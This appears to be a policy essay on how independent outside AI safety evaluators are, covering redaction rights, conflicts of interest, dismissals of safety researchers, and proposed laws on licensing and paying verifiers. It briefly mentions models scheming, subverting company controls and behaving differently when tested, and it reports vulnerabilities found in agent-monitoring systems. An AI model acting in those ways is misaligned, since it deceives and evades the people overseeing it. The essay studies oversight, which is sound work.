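By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). If so, the most likely result is an inconclusive report, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a reassuring one.

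### What a company gains by choosing its evaluators

An AI company can choose evaluators based on their past publications and decline to invite a harsh one again. It doesn't need to see a verdict first, as clients do when they shop for assessors. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a drug company biased a whole field through this kind of selection without changing anyone's mind. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

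So far, the companies have not chosen only evaluators who flatter them. Both chose METR after it had criticised their work, and Mowshowitz, who objects to OpenAI's terms, calls all four of OpenAI's assessors good picks.

OpenAI divided the questions among the outside evaluators. Apollo will study subversion, and Goodfire will look at the internals of models during training. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after their main training. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

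The division makes sense if the aim is to cover as much ground as possible with a few experts. But each assessor will often be the only outsider who has seen the evidence behind its conclusions, so another assessor is unlikely to catch a mistake. The breast implant panel had the same weakness because it had only one rheumatologist.

The companies legitimately worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch embedded teams as they work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both would protect secrets, but having the teams watched would make employees less willing to speak frankly. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would tie them more closely to that company and stop the same people from comparing two companies' safeguards.

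### Who edits the report

In the first half of 2026, evaluators had little formal independence over what they published. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement and disclosed at the top of its results that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR non-public information and then approved which parts it could disclose.

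In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which listed independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but did not explain how the evaluation should work.

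Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less independence in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without a company's consent. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had an interest in pressing the companies, but one of them said that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October.

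The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Agreement | What the company controls | What the evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Must approve publication | Anthropic will consider giving it wider rights after its current review |
| Anthropic, second tier | May require redactions, but has no veto | Challenge the redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | May require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but has no veto | Say in public whether the redactions were justified |
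| OpenAI and Apollo | May request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | May request redactions of non-public information; results on internal-only models stay private | Say that the restrictions affected its conclusions, and appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

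Two of OpenAI's conditions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. If it found a serious fault in the internal model, the board committee would read about it in the full report, but the public would not.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because employees may be mistaken, and a false statement that OpenAI had formally confirmed would be much more embarrassing for the company than an employee's informal mistake. But the rule also lets OpenAI block an inconvenient remark by refusing to confirm it. Apollo can then say publicly that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

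### Why the right to complain matters

Readers learn little from a redaction alone, because companies also have innocent reasons to hide things. Suppose a reader thinks a passage is equally likely to contain damaging evidence or only commercial secrets. If the company would black out 90% of damaging passages and 60% of merely commercial ones, seeing a redaction should raise the reader's estimate that the passage is damaging from 50% to only 60%.

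In this hypothetical case, the evaluator has read the passage and can comment on the redaction. She objects to 80% of redactions that hide damaging evidence and 10% of those that hide commercial information. The table shows what the reader should believe, based on 100 passages of each kind.

| | Damaging | Commercial | Chance the passage was damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company redacts, evaluator objects | 72 | 6 | 92% |
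| Company redacts, evaluator does not object | 18 | 54 | 25% |

As this example with invented numbers illustrates, a right to complain can recover much of what a redaction conceals. Transluce goes further and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then treat a refusal as a kind of evidence, as Milgrom and Roberts's sceptical buyers would, although they have to allow for refusals made for innocent reasons.

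The calculation assumes that the evaluator is willing to object. If she objected to only 10% of the damaging redactions, her objection would be no evidence that a redaction was damaging, since she objects to 10% of the harmless ones too. An evaluator who wants the company to invite her back has a reason to let some redactions pass.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident, and the two organisations changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

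This admission is credible because it goes against the evaluators' own interest, and it is the best evidence so far that dependence on access affects an evaluator's published work. The motive they describe is public-spirited, since future investigations could prevent future incidents, but a reader who wants to know how badly OpenAI behaved would still prefer a report that this motive hadn't influenced. The evaluators can also report only the pressure they noticed, and they may have missed more because of the bias blind spot.

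Besides redacting text, a company can limit what readers see by summarising evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company summarised but did not publish. METR noted in its review that it had not examined whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate, so readers depended on Anthropic's choice of what to summarise.

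### Colleagues, former colleagues and friends

Outside evaluators and the safety staff of AI companies belong to a small field. They read one another's papers, and people move between the two kinds of job. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had come from outside evaluators. Korbak had worked at the British government's institute and Balesni at Apollo.

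Such moves help an evaluator understand the company and may make its staff more willing to listen. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company, where pay often includes valuable shares, has a reason not to offend it, even if her current employer takes no fee from it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, which suggests the company takes this problem seriously.

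Some ties are personal or go through a third party. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected any evaluation, and the tie seems too indirect to matter as much as METR's need for access.

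Joint work is probably a more important tie. Apollo and OpenAI have together stress-tested OpenAI's methods of training models not to scheme, and they have published research on how models behave when they know someone is testing them. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert the company's controls. Apollo may be better prepared for this than anyone else. But if it found that an approach it had helped to test was failing, it might have to revise its own earlier conclusions.

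Embedding will strengthen these ties. The six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, and staff there may treat them as colleagues. A few minutes of chat with a client had no clear effect in Moore and colleagues' experiment, but several months in the same office is a much stronger test. Clubic reports that the embedded METR team is sealed off even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's information, but it also means the embedded team can't easily ask those researchers whether it has become too sympathetic to Anthropic.

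Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners work for the state, so a bank can't choose to stop hosting them, however friendly or unfriendly they become.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk. On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

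Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

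Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang's case seems to have been different. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports her account that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

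The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They were worried that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to discuss individual cases, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

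Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has good reason to avoid looking like a company that punishes safety staff. Koch and his co-authors side with the researchers, but they also help whistleblowers at AI companies, so they have a stake too. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't fairly publish, but it would probably have said much the same if it had very little.

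The dismissals could harm evaluation under either account. An OpenAI employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over his dealings with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, has a reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. Apollo's list of approved employees reduces the risk of breaking a rule by accident, but it also means the company knows exactly who has been talking. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and more than 200 researchers have asked in a public letter for protection from retaliation, among other conditions.

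Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed with METR and three other organisations in November, though METR had wanted broader terms for its own work.

### Whether dependence has silenced anyone

After the November announcement, Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for breach of copyright. The assessors published most of the restrictions themselves, so readers don't have to rely on the magazine's account of those.

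Mowshowitz is more forgiving. He thinks people should be glad that OpenAI admitted credible assessors when no one was forcing it to, but should also say clearly that it has not kept Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure forced the company to act, which would make the pilots less voluntary than he suggests.

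The strongest reply to the critics is that evaluators have repeatedly published findings that were probably unwelcome to the companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR later criticised Anthropic's account of how fast its research was accelerating. The Hugging Face report revealed the scale of OpenAI's worst known incident, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than three months later.

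METR also sometimes shows how a company's response changed its opinion. When Anthropic planned revisions to its February Risk Report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix describing the differences. Readers can compare the two and judge whether METR changed its opinion because of new evidence or out of politeness.

These examples show that access doesn't always keep evaluators silent, but not how often evaluators have softened a finding or chosen a safer question. No study seems to have measured whether dependence on AI companies changes evaluators' conclusions. METR lists evaluations with and without company involvement, but comparing the two groups can't answer this question because they cover different developers' models. A better test would give the same transcripts, which AI companies would have to supply, to two teams at random, one that hopes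 to work with the company again and one that never will. It would then compare the teams' conclusions.

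## Rules for the independence of AI evaluators and auditors

Nobody has measured how far dependence on AI companies distorts evaluators' conclusions, but evaluators, academics and legislators have written rules to limit it, some of them voluntary. METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its members apply a standard called AEF-1 to their own assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors who check a company's safety claims and practices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for evaluators who work inside a company.

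Legislators have mostly turned to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws and bills on these organisations and proposes a way to fund them.

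Many of the people who wrote these rules would have to follow them or could earn money from them. People who assess AI models wrote AEF-1, staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI. Their proposals are therefore most credible where they go against evaluators' own interests, such as a ban on owning shares or selling advice.

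### Who chooses the assessor

The table compares two state laws, a European code and a federal bill.

| Law, code or bill | Wording on independence | What the AI company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Verifiers must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Nothing, since using a verifier is voluntary |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies | Hire an auditor every year from 2028, if it is a large developer |
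| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Ensure that such evaluators test its models, if it has signed the code and can find any |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Verifiers need a licence through the Department of Commerce | Undergo an assessment every six months, if it is a very large developer |

The Illinois law goes further than California's because it makes the audit compulsory. But it requires developers to "annually retain a third party", as Charnock and colleagues quote it, so each company hires its own auditor. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not name an agency to approve the auditors. A developer could therefore interview many candidates and hire the one it expects to be most agreeable.

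In California, by contrast, the Government Operations Agency will decide who counts as a verifier, but developers don't have to use a verifier. Organisations that want the title must have it by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The European code also leaves companies to find their own evaluators. Signing it is voluntary, though a company that signs and complies is presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The meaning of "independent" was still unsettled in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications to require of external evaluators.

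Licensing limits a company to approved assessors, but the company can still pick the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms as a partial remedy. If every assessor gets the same access and the same right to publish, a company can't obtain a less revealing report by choosing an assessor who accepts less access or weaker publication rights. It could still choose one with a record of lenient findings.

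Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of verifier away from companies. One body would decide which verifiers are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign one to each company. Neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern the administrator.

This is close to what worked in Gujarat, but auditors there could be assigned at random because any competent engineer can sample a chimney. AI evaluators specialise, and an organisation that tests for help with biological weapons may know little about deception, so Kalkar and colleagues want each licence to cover a defined kind of work. If only one or two organisations hold a licence for some kind of work, everyone will know in advance who will get the job, and the administrator's choice will matter little.

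Companies will also object to giving secrets to people they did not choose. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body or a contractor check verifiers' security, and that the licensing body be able to revoke the licence of any verifier that mishandles confidential material. This answers the objection in principle, but revoking a licence does little for a company whose training methods have already leaked.

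### Who pays

Under all the voluntary proposals, an assessor's fee should not depend on the result. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by never accepting money that depends on its findings and by giving no AI developer financial control over its work. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses in every public report which arrangement applied.

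Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor paid a fixed fee may still hope for another contract, so they want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but this would be hard to do in AI auditing. A firm with four equal clients gets 25% of its fees from each. It would need seven to get below 15%, and there may not be seven leading AI companies willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take other kinds of work.

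The same problem makes the Illinois wording hard to interpret. If a developer retains an auditor every year, the fee is a financial tie between them. "Financially independent" presumably rules out shares and large side contracts, but a strict reading would exclude almost any auditor the developer paid.

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, which pays the assessors. Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would finance. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund could start quickly because it needs no new law. But a company that disliked the results could stop contributing, and the companies would influence the fund from the start, even though it is meant to make assessors independent of them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its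 members use third-party assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with them.

Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay in advance, and the fee would depend on how complex the assessment was. The administrator would pay verifiers for reaching agreed milestones, whatever they concluded. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget, and the fund would have an independent audit each year.

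They draw on several existing arrangements, none of which quite fits:

- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, collects compulsory fees from American companies. The fees pay for the board's supervision of auditors, but each company still pays its own auditor.
- Meta put $130 million into a trust to run its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. The trust holds the contracts with board members, so Meta can't simply dismiss them, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money.
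- The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry. Its committees review research independently of both funders.
- Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's review of their trials.

The drug fees are the most useful precedent because they show that an industry can pay for its own assessment without choosing the assessor. But the FDA is a government agency whose own staff review drugs, whereas the proposed fund would hire private verifiers, who would compete for its contracts and so have a reason to please its administrator. If the administrator wanted to avoid trouble with the industry, verifiers might learn to avoid it too. Verifiers would also gain from a larger fund, and so from findings that made more assessment seem necessary.

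Brundage and colleagues also consider letting insurers hire the auditors, as Ronen proposed for company accounts. This only works for risks that insurers cover, and some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer also has little reason to care about harm beyond its policy limit, and the worst AI accidents would exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

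### Which ties to ban and which to disclose

Many people who understand advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them and own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore would bar the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company but let other members of the audit team hold them if they disclose them. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule that excludes from the assessment anyone who owns such shares or has close family who do.

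The stricter rule protects better against bias, since a junior member who runs the crucial test can influence the verdict as much as the person who signs it. But it may leave too few qualified people, because former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice. Someone with an ordinary pension may also own a small part of several AI companies through index funds. That conflict is trivial for most people by Thompson's test of severity, and a rule that counted it would exclude nearly everyone.

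Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They concede that a lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

Kalkar and colleagues would ban verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess or charging them to fix the faults they find. Congress imposed a similar ban on financial auditors in 2002. Under such a rule, Anthropic and Accenture would have to look closely at their other business with each other. A small nonprofit that only does evaluations would have no such business to give up.

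None of these rules deals with shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology that describes "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often know one another and think about AI's dangers in similar ways. Such evaluators may overlook or exaggerate the same risks as the companies. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure this kind of conflict. They are not neutral themselves, since they argue throughout for more attention to everyday harms and less to catastrophes.

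Disclosure is a weaker requirement than a ban, but evaluators have often failed to meet even that. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each report on whether it explained how the organisation chose its evaluators, what conflicts of interest those evaluators had, and what contracts or payments were involved. Only three reports addressed any of these subjects, mostly in relation to the people hired to provide human scores for comparison.

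All three were developers' reports on their own models. None of the seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and government institutes got any credit in this category. The category combines several subjects, so the result doesn't show how many evaluators had conflicts of interest to report, and some may have thought they had none. Staufer and colleagues also scored only what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators did their work.

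Some evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, now disclose more. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists potential conflicts of interest among the things every evaluator should report.

### What access to guarantee

An assessor with no ties to a company can still reach the wrong verdict if the company decides what she sees. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that the amount of access evaluators get shapes their whole method. Kalkar and colleagues quote a harsher description of an assessment limited to what the developer chooses to show: "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

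Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit one of four assurance levels, so that readers can see its limits. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. A reader who saw "level 1" on a reassuring report would therefore know that it depended on the company's honesty. At the second level, the auditor gets more private information and examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, she could rule out that the company had deceived her in any important way. Nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth level.

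Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees who assess the same risks. A company could refuse a request for further access only for a specific reason, which it would have to tell the evaluator. The assessment would run continuously, because a company can change its systems the day after an evaluator leaves.

Under this rule, a company that gives a bad reason still wins the dispute, although the evaluator can complain publicly. Kalkar and colleagues would instead send the dispute to an arbitrator whose decision is final and binding. The company could suggest other evidence that would answer the same question, as large online platforms can when researchers request their data under the EU's Digital Services Act. This is a much stronger guarantee, but it needs a law and an arbitrator who understands the technology and can settle the dispute before the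 company releases the model.

Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier conclude that there was insufficient evidence to decide. If the only choices were pass and fail, a verifier who had found no fault might feel obliged to pass a system she had barely seen, and the company could benefit by hiding things from her. But the third verdict only helps if it has consequences, because a company that may release its model after "insufficient evidence" will often prefer that verdict to a fail.

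AEF-1 can't be enforced in this way. SecureBio follows the standard and promises to say publicly when its access was inadequate, but it still got no more than four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

Most of these rules help evaluators whom a company has invited. Studies cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) report that researchers who test a model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats, and these studies have led to calls for a legal safe harbour. The more than 200 researchers who signed September's open letter also wanted protection from retaliation. Protecting uninvited researchers matters for independence because they have no future access to lose. But they can examine only what the public can use, so they can't replace assessors inside the company.

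### Who controls the report

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see it first and could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the recommendations, and serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board. The developer would then publish a plan for addressing the findings.

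Under SecureBio's similar principles, developers have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and SecureBio controls the analysis in its own public reports. Yet its current agreement with Anthropic lets Anthropic approve what SecureBio publishes. The principles and the agreement may be compatible if Anthropic approves everything or objects only to the release of secrets, but an evaluator's principles can't guarantee publication of a report that the company may lawfully block.

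Brundage and colleagues allow the company to correct factual errors in a draft, and would put its objections on record so that readers could see what the auditor changed. This seems wise, since a record of OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report would have let readers judge the changes METR and Redwood made in response.

Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, the licensing body would receive every full report, including the confidential parts. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to fix something. The public would get only a short formal statement of what the verifier had tested, the overall result and its limitations. The public would learn less than under Charnock and colleagues' plan, but someone outside the company with the power to act would know everything the verifier knew. A verifier could also combine the two plans by giving the full report to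 a regulator and a detailed redacted one to everyone else.

### Whether licences prevent rubber-stamping

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that licensing keeps them from rubber-stamping companies' claims. Keller Scholl, who wrote about AI audits for the publication *Transformer* in July 2026, expects competition to favour verifiers that are fast and cheap. The two disagree about whether verifiers' fear of losing a licence would outweigh their wish to win customers.

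Whether the threat of losing a licence deters a verifier from cutting corners depends partly on how often the licensing body re-checks assessments and how often it detects the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a verifier saves $200,000 on each assessment by cutting corners and would lose a licence worth $2 million in future profits if caught. If the licensing body re-checks 5% of assessments and always detects cut corners, the expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which is less than the verifier saves. To deter it, the body would have to re-check more than 10% of assessments, or more than 20% if it detected only half of the cases it re-checked.

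Past cases support Scholl's side of the argument, at least about licences alone. Gujarat's pollution auditors needed a certificate that the regulator could revoke, and they still invented readings. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008 also had official designation. Freedman's argument holds only if the licensing body re-examines verifiers' work and is willing to punish them.

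Several proposals include a body to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the power to revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body review randomly chosen assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that prompted credible complaints. They also suggest mixing simulated cases into verifiers' ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. For example, the body might send out a model with a known fault and see which verifiers find it.

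Simulated cases are especially valuable in this field because repeating an assessment proves less than it did in Gujarat. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so two honest teams may get different results. In a simulated case, the licensing body knows what the verifier should find because it planted the fault. Simulations test competence and effort in the kinds of cases the body can imitate, but a verifier may still favour a familiar client in a real assessment.

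Some legal incentives work against independence. A Connecticut law passed in May set up a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a company that passes verification can use that as evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to take part, but it also makes a pass from a lenient verifier more valuable. A federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. DeFond and his colleagues thought fear of lawsuits helped keep financial auditors honest, and the draft would remove most of that fear for carelessness and sincere bias. But few verifiers might accept the work if missing one danger could bankrupt them.

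The White House accord that AI companies signed in September relies on voluntary promises. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this kind of self-regulation could weaken independent verification. They also report that Anthropic has proposed binding rules to Congress, in a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A system could do a lot of harm without reaching that threshold, though the threshold might be sensible for an emergency power.

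### Rotation, government evaluators and the shortage of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Until this small group grows, evaluators will have to be chosen from it even under rules that exclude some people or forbid repeat work.

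The shortage would hamper compulsory rotation most. If a company had to change evaluators every two or three years, no evaluator could expect to keep it as a client for long, and each new team might find what the last one had missed. But METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research depended heavily on two of the company's own researchers. A new team would start with less knowledge and probably depend more on the company's researchers. It might also consist of the old team's friends and former colleagues. Rotation is also hard to combine with continuous embedding, because an evaluator who stays long enough to understand a company may grow fond of it. Staggered terms, with one organisation arriving before the other leaves, would preserve some of the knowledge, but the company would have to host two teams for a while.

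Training more evaluators would help with all of this. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew. They would recruit people who know the places where AI is used, such as hospitals or schools, as well as people who know the models. Many of these recruits would have no ties to AI companies. But they would be less useful for judging whether a company's training rewards a model for deception, because most people with experience of that question work at the companies or recently left them.

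Governments can employ evaluators who need no fees from companies. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, far more than any nonprofit evaluator. Governments can also give inspectors a legal right to enter companies' premises, as they do for banks and nuclear power stations. No private AI evaluator has this right.

Making evaluators public employees also has drawbacks. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps, budget restrictions and changes of political direction as reasons to keep the licensing body at some distance from government, and the same problems affect a government that does the testing itself. A specialist may not stay long if an AI company would pay several times as much. Government-led assessments also rarely result in public reports, according to Brundage and colleagues, who describe the British institute as a partial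 exception.

Governments also have a stake in the results of evaluations. A government may want its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and it may be a large customer for the systems it tests. After an accident, it may want to show that its inspectors were not to blame. Funding an evaluator through taxes or a compulsory levy can end its dependence on company fees, but the government would still have these interests. If only government officials could read the full reports, the public would have to trust those officials much as it now has to trust the companies.
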